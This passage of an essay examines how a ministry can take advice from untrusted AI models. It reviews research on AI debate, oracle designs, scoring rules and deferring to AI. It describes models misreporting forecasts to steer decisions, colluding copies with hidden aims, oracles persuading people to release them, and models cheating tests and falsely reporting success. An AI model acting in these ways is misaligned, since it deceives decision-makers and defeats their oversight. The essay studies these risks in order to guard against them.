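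The case for an opponent who can produce the four missing evaluations still holds, because the minister's office can check that they exist. The problem matters for claims that rest on a model's judgement, such as how well the pilots' results would carry over to the rest of the country. For those claims, adding advisers may only give each of them less reason to be candid.

### Advisers who each speak for their own option

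Ministers often hear from people who each know one proposal well and want it to win. Suppose one model advises on the retraining programme and another on a wage subsidy, and each has only the evidence on its own scheme. Each scheme independently has a 30% chance of working. The minister will fund whichever looks more likely to work, provided the chance is at least 50%.

Teja and colleagues show that an adviser in this situation can gain by being dishonest. If both advisers design studies that reveal the truth, each wins the money 25.5% of the time. But if the subsidy's adviser stays honest, the retraining adviser can raise its chance of winning to 42% by choosing a study that a failing programme also passes three times in seven. The advisers are rivals, but neither can expose the other because neither knows anything about the other's programme.

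They also prove that the minister can restore honesty by committing to a decision rule in advance. For example, the minister could fund only schemes whose evidence leaves no doubt, so a study that can pass failing schemes would not secure funding. But all policy evidence leaves some doubt, and a minister facing a scheme that looks 60% likely to work will be tempted to break the rule.

Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues (2025) show in *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure* that the value of the final choice falls by at most a factor of about 22 compared with full information, however selectively rivals like these reveal their own quality. This loose guarantee might reassure someone choosing between job applicants, but it no longer holds when an option can be worse than choosing nothing, as a bad policy can.

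*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) is more hopeful. It shows that a person advised by several AI models can do nearly as well as with one perfectly aligned model, even if none of the models is aligned. This requires that some weighted combination of the models' aims comes close to the person's own. In the paper's example, a doctor consults several medical models, each of which aims for the best treatment but also favours one company's drugs. If every company has a model, averaging the models' aims cancels out the favouritism and leaves the doctor's aim.

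The condition is easy to break without noticing. Suppose a minister is choosing a firm to run retraining courses. One model favours Northgate's bid, another favours Calder's by the same amount, and both otherwise share the minister's aims. Averaging the models' aims cancels out this favouritism. But if the ministry could also run the courses itself, both models have a reason to favour hiring a firm, and no weighting of their aims removes that shared bias. The minister could hear a fierce argument about the bids without ever hearing the case for the ministry running the courses.

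Collina and colleagues tested the condition on moral judgements, film ratings and opinion polls. Weighted combinations of models matched human preferences considerably better than any single model did. In two of these tests, they created the different models by rewording one prompt, so the models' errors were scattered around a common target. The errors of models that all lean the same way would not be scattered like this. The theory also assumes that the user knows how each model will respond in any conversation, but ministers do not know this.

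### How AI debate works

AI researchers became interested in opposing advisers while working on a different problem, how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI models argue for different answers to a question and a person judges which argued better. The models' only goal is to win. The hope, as Collina and colleagues summarise it, is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

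The debate should narrow to a point the judge can check. For example, one model claims that a retraining programme raises employment. The other replies that the northern pilot, on which the claim depends, used a bad comparison group. The first answers that the two groups had similar earnings for three years before the course. The judge can settle this from a single table, without reading the evaluation. If both models expect the argument to end in a check like this, neither should make a claim that would fail it.

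Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews the main experiments of 2023 and 2024, in which the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate, and in one of the experiments many of their mistakes occurred because the consultant had obscured relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a 2024 finding that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate.

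Two studies from 2024 differed on how much debate helps. Khan and colleagues found clear gains when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues also covered mathematics, coding and logic, mostly letting the judge see the same material as the debaters, and found smaller and less consistent gains. Some of the benefit of debate may therefore come from two models searching a text for quotations, rather than from better reasoning by the judge. That would still help a minister with several hundred unread pages, who is in much the same position as a judge who cannot see the text.

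### What happens when people judge

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran the experiment closest to a policy dispute. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. Participants questioned either two models arguing opposite sides or one model arguing a randomly chosen side.

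In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. About half the human participants started with a false general belief about the topic. The study also tried AI models as judges.

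| Judges | Accuracy before and after one adviser | Accuracy before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People judging COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| People judging unfamiliar science (Carro and colleagues) | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 judging unfamiliar science (Carro and colleagues) | 84% → 77% | 85% → 79% |

In both studies, people improved after a debate but not after hearing one adviser. Rahman and colleagues also found that when a single adviser was wrong and the participant had started out right, the participant ended with the right answer only 49% of the time. Debate also left people's confidence better matched to their accuracy.

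The improvements are modest. People in Carro's study were still wrong 42% of the time after a debate, and their large gain partly reflects a low starting point. In Rahman's study, the advantage over a single adviser was 15 percentage points for people with mainstream views but only 5 for sceptics, and the 5-point advantage could be due to chance.

When Carro and colleagues combined the separate judgements of several people who had read a debate, giving more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. If that holds for officials, the minister should ask several of them to read the exchange and each record a view before the meeting.

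### What makes a critic useful

AI judges gave much less consistent results. In Carro's study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. An office that wanted to save the minister's time by having a model judge the debate would need to know whether debate makes that model more or less accurate.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had strong models solve programming and logic problems. Another copy of the strong model criticised each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, mainly because judges stopped approving wrong answers. It made no difference for the other two pairs.

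In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge treated its objections as one more opinion to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible. If a minister's office can't check what the opposing model says, it has two unverified accounts instead of one and will probably believe the more fluent one.

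Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. An office short of time could therefore ask for one objection to each brief and use the time saved to check that objection.

Developers can also use debate to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its answer. The Gemini model learned to write wrong answers that the judge would accept, and its accuracy eventually fell. When they also trained it to act as a critic, rewarded whenever the judge rejected an answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, but accuracy no longer collapsed.

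In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because long answers swayed the judge. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but left out details that might have helped. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. They could see the problem because mathematics has right answers. If a developer trained models to debate policy in front of human raters, a critic that had learned to win by sounding thorough would look like a success.

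### Arguments too tangled to refute

Debate relies on the honest side being able to point to the flaw in the other side's argument. A dishonest debater can make that impossible by breaking an easy question into many difficult claims, at least one of which is false. The opponent may be sure that something is wrong but unable to say where. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020.

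An adviser could do this to the minister with a statistical model of the whole economy. The model predicts that a national programme would pay for itself, but the result depends on a hundred assumptions about wages, local demand and how long people stay in new jobs, each of which looks reasonable. An opponent who replies that the result can't be right, but can't name the faulty assumption, will seem to be losing.

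*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the opponent's task. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The opponent, called the estimator, assigns each claim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then pick a claim it thinks the estimator has misjudged, say whether the probability is too high or too low, and defend that answer in the next round.

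Suppose the estimator gives each of the hundred assumptions an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The estimator has expressed serious doubt about the conclusion without having to say which assumption is wrong, and the prover now has to show that a specific estimate is wrong.

A good argument may also have a hundred steps, however. If the true probability of each step is 99.9%, the conclusion is about 90% likely. But the estimator's figure for any one step is wrong by less than a percentage point, so the prover can't point to a single large mistake. The method therefore works only for stable arguments, meaning those where small changes in these probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. When an argument is unstable, an honest estimator can still defeat a dishonest prover, but an honest prover may fail to establish something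 true. In policy, this would protect the minister from bad schemes supported by elaborate modelling, but it would also lead the minister to reject some good ones.

### Questions with no answer key

In each of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer. Rahman and colleagues chose contentious claims, but scientists had already checked them against published research. Whether to extend the retraining programme, however, also depends on which results the minister values most.

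Debate should still help expose some of the problems in a brief. An opponent can show that the brief omitted four evaluations, or that one comparison group was badly chosen, and officials can check both claims. But sometimes neither model has made a false claim that the other could refute. If the supporter reports the average pilot's gain of 4.8 percentage points and the opponent reports a gain of 1.8 points across all participants, both figures are correct. The debate will at least show the minister that there is a choice of measure. Which measure the minister accepts may depend on how well each model argues, and the experiments give no reason to expect it to be the better one.

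Elasky and colleagues regard the use of debate on questions like these as a hypothesis for further work. Researchers could test it without an answer key by giving one group of officials a week to read all the evaluations, giving other groups either a single adviser's brief or a debate, and seeing which of these groups makes decisions closest to the first group's. They could also use old policies whose results are now known, provided the models had no access to those results. Both tests would show whether an opposing adviser makes up for not having read the evidence, though neither would determine what the minister ought to value.

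### When the opponents think alike

An office might get two opposing advisers by running the same model twice with opposite instructions, as most of the experiments did. This counters a model's preference fairly well, because one copy has to argue against it, but it doesn't help with considerations the model misses. If a model has a 30% chance of missing an important consideration, two copies that share every weakness will both miss it 30% of the time, compared with 9% for two models with unrelated weaknesses.

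Models from different companies aren't fully independent either, since their developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. In the Japanese election test, all the models steered left-leaning voters toward the same small party. Three companies' writing assistants also distorted people's opinions in much the same direction. An opposing adviser with the same biases would be unlikely to point them out.

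The most direct evidence on diversity concerns AI judges rather than advisers. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI models read a debate and then discuss it. In panels of seven models from different companies, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. In panels made up of copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, a change that could be due to chance. The copies tended to adopt the majority view, whether or not it was right. Copies in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer about twice as often as copies in a mistaken minority switched to the right one. In the mixed panels of seven, models in a mistaken minority switched more often than those in a correct minority.

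The advisers also have to be genuinely opposed. Kenton and colleagues used one model for both roles, but training rewarded each role for defeating the other. An office that only instructs two models to disagree has no such assurance that they really will. If both have the same hidden aim, they could argue about everything except the advice that serves it, and the minister would see what looked like a thorough debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the related concern that debaters who stay honest and follow the rules can still pursue hidden objectives through what they write.

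Using a trusted model as the opponent greatly reduces the risk of coordination, but trusted models are usually weaker. One may find only half the unfavourable results and be no better than the minister's own staff at spotting errors. An office could use both a capable untrusted opponent from another company to find objections and a trusted model to look for what neither side has mentioned. Nobody has tested this combination on policy advice.

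### A parliament of advisers

*Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to*, a post by joshc, makes the more ambitious proposal of training many AI agents, rather than two, under slightly different conditions to form a "parliament of advisors". A developer could ask it, for example, whether to release a new model. The agents would do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate, then give a combined answer.

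The agents would first learn on questions about which their graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, rather than whether guns should be legal. Graders would reward habits such as changing one's mind in response to evidence and identifying important uncertainties. To test the result, developers could withhold everything written after 2020 and see whether the agents forecast later events or rediscover later findings. joshc thinks the developer should defer to the agents if they reach better conclusions than people would.

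According to the post, the parliament fails if the agents are badly misaligned to begin with. An agent that wants human approval, or is working toward some other end, could appear to seek the truth throughout its training. The parliament is therefore a way to get more out of agents that already mostly try to do their job, and it doesn't make untrusted advisers trustworthy.

One commenter doubted that even this much would work. The commenter argued that training agents not to look badly misaligned will produce agents that don't look it, and that many will have confused or unstable goals somewhere between honesty and scheming, which grouping them wouldn't reliably correct. Joshc replied that people have messy goals too, yet human institutions often improve over time. The commenter answered that we have long experience of how people's goals change and almost none of how an AI's might.

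A more immediate problem is that agents trained under slightly different conditions would resemble Carro's panels of copies more than the mixed panels. In the panels of copies, the majority tended to win whether it was right or not. Requiring the panel to agree lowered the accuracy of three-member panels from 49% to 44%. A parliament would probably do better if its members came from different developers and voted separately.

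The combined answer would also leave out the disagreement between advisers, which George most wanted a president to hear. If 60 agents favour extending the retraining programme and 40 favour longer trials, "extend" is a poor summary. The minister would learn more from the best argument on each side and an explanation of the disputed fact or value that divides them.

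## Which questions can safely be put to an untrusted adviser?

Rewriting a memo and having an opponent challenge its author both deal with advice that a model has already written. The minister's office can also limit what it asks for. A model has little room to steer anyone when it adds up a column of figures, but plenty when it recommends a policy.

### From calculations to recommendations

Here are five kinds of question about the retraining programme, starting with the easiest to check.

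| Kind of question | Example | How the office can check the answer | What a biased adviser can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs and calculations | What would 40,000 places cost at €3,000 each? | Do the sum again | Supply a bad figure, if the office lets it choose the inputs |
| Facts with sources | Which pilots found no gain, and on which pages do the reports say so? | Open the reports | Leave out a pilot, if nobody counts them |
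| Forecasts with a date | How many people in the northern district will be unemployed on 31 December? | Wait and compare | Distort the few forecasts that matter to it |
| Lists of considerations | What could go wrong with a national programme? | Judge each item | Leave out the most important item |
| Open recommendations | Should we extend the programme? | No check at an acceptable cost | Select, frame and argue as it likes |

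An untrusted model is most useful when finding an answer takes much longer than checking it. An official might need three days to find every failed pilot scheme, but ten minutes to check the page references that a model supplies. Lists of considerations can also save time. If the model's list includes a shortage of trainers at rural colleges, someone can ring the colleges to check. The office can use the model to add to its own list, as long as nobody assumes that the result is complete.

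Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, similarly sorts research by how people judge it. In some fields, they only need to see whether a number, such as a model's error in predicting text, has improved. In what he calls normal science, they rely on experiments or on formal methods such as mathematical proof. Conceptual research has neither, so people can judge it only by thinking and arguing. His examples include philosophy, futurism and some political debate. He thinks humanity has a fairly weak record of judging such work, because people disagree about it so widely and for so long.

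This classification doesn't depend on how hard the work is to produce. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but physicists could test it, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. Questions about the future can count as conceptual even though they have true answers, because the answers arrive too late. An office can easily check a forecast of December's unemployment if it can wait until January, but a minister who must decide this week can only think the forecast through or check the forecaster's record.

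People also judge work partly by who produced it. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent so much detail. If Bob were superintelligent, the detail would prove very little. An office that consults an untrusted model similarly knows too little about the model to trust an answer because of its source, so its check on the answer has to be good enough on its own.

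### Judgement calls inside checkable questions

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) divides tasks into crisp ones, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph shows a bus, even though nobody can define exactly what makes it show one. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

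Tasks that look clear-cut can contain many small judgements. Suppose a government office wants to know the cost of 40,000 training places. Multiplying by €3,000 per place gives €120 million, which any calculator can confirm. But someone has to decide whether the €3,000 should include childcare for trainees, and whether colleges could provide 40,000 places at the price paid in the pilots. If the office asks the model for "the cost", the model makes these decisions. The office can avoid this by supplying the inputs itself, so that the model does only arithmetic that the office can check.

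A model doesn't need a hidden aim to make errors that people miss. Training it on human approval removes the mistakes that raters notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones that raters overlook. Models may also make kinds of errors that people seldom make and so don't look for. According to Bowkis and colleagues, on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reports success in 29% of samples. Researchers can catch this because code is comparatively easy to check. Similarly, an adviser writing a policy brief might be unable to work out whether results from the pilot programs would carry over to the rest of the country, and write a confident paragraph anyway.

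An office might split an open question into twenty checkable ones. This helps, but someone still has to combine the answers. Suppose the odds that retraining works start out even, and five evaluations each double them. If the evaluations are independent, the odds become 32 to 1, or 97%. If all five used the same doubtful comparison group, they may be worth little more than one evaluation, which would give odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. The model could have reported every evaluation correctly in both cases. Bowkis and colleagues regard combining such overlapping evidence as one of the hardest tasks to supervise, so an office that asks small questions should be cautious about letting the same model combine the answers.

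### AI that only answers questions

AI safety researchers were interested in restricting AI to answering questions long before chatbots were useful to ministers. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined such a system, which it called an Oracle AI, and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. An oracle can still affect the world through the people who read its answers.

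Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe two designs meant to work under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, that it tries to maximise a reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, which would bring it the highest reward.

Their "counterfactual" oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. Suppose the minister's office asks it how many people will be unemployed in December. In a small, random share of cases, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the official figure and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle gets no reward and is switched off before the office reads its answer. Manipulating the reader can't increase its reward, so it does best to answer as if nobody will read what it writes. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks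 with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) models the same design in a formal diagram and finds that the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies disappears, because what happens after people read the answer no longer affects the reward.

The disadvantage is that the oracle describes a world in which nobody has read its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors reacted to the predictions. A company that would have made a profit of 6 without a published forecast made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. A ministry might not mind this, because a warning of high unemployment is useful if the government then prevents it.

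A bigger restriction is that the machine must be able to score the hidden answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. To ask whether a national retraining programme would raise employment, the government would have to be willing to launch one without seeing the answer. The office also mustn't put a hidden question to a second oracle, because the first might expect this and predict what happens after people read the second oracle's answer.

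The design also depends on the oracle optimizing only for its reward. A model with a planted loyalty to Northgate might give up some reward to win Northgate the contract. The minister would still read its answer nearly every time, so randomly hiding answers would do little to restrain the model.

### How much can two bits do?

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth" oracle, chooses from a short list of answers that people have judged safe. A choice between two equally likely answers carries one bit of information, and a choice among *N* equally likely answers carries log₂*N* bits. If the office lets the model choose between stopping the retraining programme, running longer trials, extending it to some regions and extending it nationwide, the answer carries two bits. A 1,000-word memo would carry 3,000 bits even if the writer had only eight equally likely candidates for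 each word.

An adviser that can only pick one of four answers, a two-bit reply, has no room for flattery, selected evidence or frightening language. Because the office writes the list, the adviser also can't steer the choice by surrounding one option with absurd alternatives. But one of the four answers is "Extend nationwide", and if the minister does whatever the model picks, the model controls €120 million of public money. A length limit reduces an adviser's power to persuade, but the adviser's power to decide still depends on how readily the minister defers to it.

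Armstrong and O'Rourke were mainly worried about an oracle persuading people to release it from confinement, which probably takes more than a word or two. In policy advice, even an answer that short can cause harm. It also gives no reasons, so an office that could catch a misquoted evaluation in a memo has nothing to check in the bare answer "nationwide."

Short answers that are safe individually can be dangerous together. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask two oracles for half the answer each. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. They consider this safe only if people can verify and reward the first half before asking for the second. For the same reason, an oracle's objective should include only the reward for its current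 answer. Otherwise it could give a series of individually harmless answers that together advance its own goal. A minister who puts fifty four-way choices to the same model in a year receives only 100 bits, but those answers could shape most of a department's work.

The best questions for an untrusted adviser are those whose correct answer doesn't depend on what the adviser says. If an office asks which employment scheme will still have funding in two years, naming a scheme may be enough to secure its funding, and the adviser will then appear to have forecast well.

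They also suggest a way to score some recommendations that have no obvious right answer. If the oracle recommends a research project, the funder can pay for that project and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The minister could ask which district should get the retraining programme next, start it there and in a district picked at random, and compare the results. One comparison would be weak evidence, because districts differ for many reasons, but thirty might be fairly strong evidence. This method can't help with a decision the government makes only once.

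### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts with dates have become more useful to governments because AI is now so good at making them. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a major forecasting tournament, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, and that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that one forecasting company, Mantic, has worked for the British government.

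Developers can build a track record quickly by giving a model only the information available on some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. They can also train a model on its accuracy, but they need to measure accuracy in a way that rewards honesty. Suppose a model's actual estimate of an event's probability is 60%. If its score is the probability it states when the event happens, and one minus that probability when it doesn't, an honest report scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average. Claiming to be certain that the event will happen scores 0.60, so this rule rewards exaggeration.

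A better rule charges the forecaster the square of its error. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, its expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The forecaster can't change *q*(1 − *q*), which measures how unpredictable the event is. The rest of the average penalty is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If the true chance is 60%, the average penalty is 0.24 for reporting 60%, 0.33 for reporting 30% and 0.40 for reporting 100%. Economists call a scoring rule strictly proper if honesty is the forecaster's only best choice. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, explain why "strictly" matters. An expert who is paid $5 whatever they predict has no reason to lie but also none to be accurate.

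These rules assume that the forecast doesn't influence the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) connects this problem to oracle AI, since developers could train an oracle on such a rule and people would then act on its forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak is above 50%. If distancing always prevents an outbreak, no forecast can be right, because a forecast of 90% leads to no outbreak and a forecast of 10% leads to one.

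The government can avoid this problem by asking for two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. Both can be correct, because neither depends on what the government does after reading them. A minister choosing between policies wants this kind of conditional forecast anyway. But as Boeken and colleagues show, ordinary scoring rules still don't make honesty the forecaster's best choice.

### The forecast that nobody scores

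Suppose the minister can afford a wage subsidy (A) or the retraining programme (B), but not both, and asks a model how likely each is to succeed. The true chances are 50% for A and 60% for B. A model steering the minister towards A reports 50% for A and 30% for B. The minister chooses A and later scores the forecast for A, which was accurate. Because B is never run, the minister can't score the false forecast for it.

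Under the squared penalty, the adviser's expected penalty on A is 0.25. If the adviser had been honest, the minister would have chosen B, and the expected penalty would have been 0.24. Changing the minister's decision therefore raised the adviser's expected penalty by only 0.01.

Even an adviser with no interest in policy can have a reason to misreport its forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) in which one option succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%. The original example uses a different scoring rule, but a squared-error penalty leads to the same result. An honest forecaster expects to lose 0.25 if the decision-maker takes the better option and only 0.19 if they take the worse one, because the worse option's outcome is easier to predict. A forecaster that cares only about its score will therefore understate the better option's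 chances. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best.

Decision markets, in which several experts revise a shared forecast and earn money for improving it, have a similar flaw. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company is choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. The last expert to forecast agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for wind was already right. If the expert instead corrects the forecast for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for the correction.

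Conditional forecasts have other weaknesses. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary forecasts when the Forecasting Research Institute tested both about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still behind the best humans. A correct conditional forecast can also mislead. If the minister would extend the retraining programme only in a good year for the economy, employment will probably be higher after an extension, even if the courses achieve nothing. The minister wants to know whether the programme would raise employment, and can't learn that from the forecast.

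### Choosing at random, and other remedies

A forecaster can safely lie about an option only if it knows that the minister won't choose that option. Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that every expert always has a reason to be honest only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The decision-maker must also divide each forecast's score by the probability of choosing the option it was about. If the minister chooses the better-looking policy 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, the penalty for a forecast about the less likely policy is multiplied by ten. The extra weight cancels out the lower chance of being scored, so the forecaster expects the same penalty as if the minister had tried both policies and scored both forecasts.

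Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If students know which question that will be, they'll neglect the others. If the assistant might mark any question, and gives more weight to those less likely to be chosen, students have reason to work on them all.

Reporting B's 60% chance as 30% now adds 0.09 to the adviser's expected penalty. The drawback is that the minister sometimes has to take the worse option on purpose, which *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes as building inefficiency into the decision. With A at 50% and B at 60%, choosing A a tenth of the time lowers the overall chance of success by only one percentage point. If one of the options is disastrous, the harm could be enormous. The minister can make the random choice rarer, but then the scores need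 larger multipliers. An option chosen once in a thousand times needs its score multiplied by a thousand, and as the chance approaches zero, the decision-maker's largest possible payout grows without limit. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random, and that training an AI this way would need enormous amounts of data if the chances were very small.

It's hard to imagine a minister telling parliament that a lottery had cancelled the national retraining programme. A lottery among districts would be easier to defend and would produce better evidence than the pilots did.

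Random choice offers little protection against an adviser with its own stake in the decision. Reporting B as 49% raises the chance of A from 10% to 90% and adds only about 0.012 to the adviser's expected penalty, so the adviser will do this if getting A is worth more to it than about 0.015 points. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) observes that earlier work on decision markets assumed experts had no direct interest in the decision. Chen and colleagues describe Boutilier's remedy, which is to compensate experts when the decision-maker chooses an option they like less. This requires the decision-maker to know what the expert wants, which nobody knows for an untrusted model.

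Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker can avoid the lottery by asking a single expert for a recommendation and rewarding the expert according to the result. If the adviser earns one point when the chosen policy succeeds, its expected score is 0.6 for recommending B and 0.5 for recommending A. The minister must decide in advance exactly what counts as success and how much it counts, which is one of the hardest parts of the retraining decision. Hudson points out that the forecasts may also be valuable in themselves, and a recommendation alone doesn't provide them.

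Hudson's solution is to ask two forecasters and score each against the other. Suppose one reports B as 30% and the other honestly reports 60%. If the minister follows the more optimistic forecast for each option, B goes ahead, and the liar expects to lose 0.09 points to its rival. Steering the minister toward a more predictable option gives neither forecaster an advantage, because it improves both scores equally. Hudson proved that honest forecasts for the best option are the only stable outcome, and the method worked in a simple simulation. But the main proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. Two models that both wanted the wage subsidy could both report B as 30%.

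### How sound must the advice be?

None of these methods makes an adviser perfectly reliable, so the office needs to know how much reliability is enough. Suppose good advice gains the minister *G* compared with deciding without it, and bad advice loses the minister *L*. If the advice is sound with probability *p*, following it is worthwhile only when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, so *p* must exceed *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*). If the loss is nine times the gain, the advice must be sound more than 90% of the time, and if it is 99 times the gain, more than 99% of the time.

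Checking answers lowers this requirement. The next table keeps the nine-to-one ratio and assumes that checks are free, that they never reject good advice, and that rejecting bad advice leaves the minister no worse off.

| Share of bad advice that the office catches | How often the adviser must be sound |
|---|---|
| None | More than 90% |
| Half | More than 82% |
| 90% | More than 47% |
| 99% | More than 8% |

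An office that can catch nearly every mistake in a calculation can get useful calculations from a model that is usually wrong. For an open recommendation, where it might catch very few mistakes, it needs an adviser that is nearly always right. The stakes also matter, because a recommendation that is impossible to check can still be harmless, such as one about which font to use in a leaflet.

It's also much harder to show that an adviser is reliable enough on the questions where reliability matters most. An adviser that is right 90% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 29 answers right in a row, so the office would need 29 right answers in a row before it could be reasonably confident that an adviser does better than 90%. To be equally confident that it does better than 99%, the office would need 299. It could test a forecasting model on that many past events in an afternoon. But a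 minister who makes three major decisions a year would need almost ten years to collect 29 answers, and even then might not know which were right.

The adviser's track record also has to come from questions similar to the one being asked. Sound answers to routine questions are poor evidence of how it will advise on the few decisions that affect any hidden aim it has.

### The questions that this leaves out

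An obvious objection from people who work on AI strategy is that an office following these rules will get help with arithmetic but not with the questions it most needs answered. Slow arithmetic is not why people lose elections or wars. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a human forecaster who also works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that producing accurate forecasts may now be easier than working out how to use them.

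The break-even rule partly supports this objection, because it compares the advice with what the minister would do alone. If a government faces a crisis and has no good plan, bad advice may not make things much worse. If good advice would help three times as much as bad advice would hurt, the adviser needs to be sound only a little more than 25% of the time. Such a government should perhaps listen to a model that it wouldn't trust with the retraining programme.

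Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* takes the objection further. It argues that as AI becomes more capable, people who refuse to defer to it will fall behind those who do, and that eventually humans won't be able to control it anyway. The author thinks that if there is no time for anything better, the best strategy is probably to hand AI systems almost all the work of managing AI risk, including strategic decisions. The author would much prefer to have more time, and says that deferring in a rush would be hugely risky.

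The post sets demanding conditions for deferring to AI systems. The systems must not be scheming, meaning secretly working against the people they serve, and they must try to do well even on confusing work that nobody can check. They also need good judgement in areas that provide little feedback. The post expresses hope that systems which start out good enough would improve the next generation's alignment and judgement, but leaves open how easy it would be to reach that starting point. Most of the post assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming. It therefore argues for making an adviser trustworthy before deferring to it, and offers little support for deferring to an untrusted one.

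Redwood Research also describes a more cautious arrangement that would suit a ministry better. People can defer to AI on some tasks but keep making strategic choices themselves until they have AI that is fit to make them. The retraining minister might let a model reconcile the ten pilots' accounts without supervision, but continue to decide what the programme is for.

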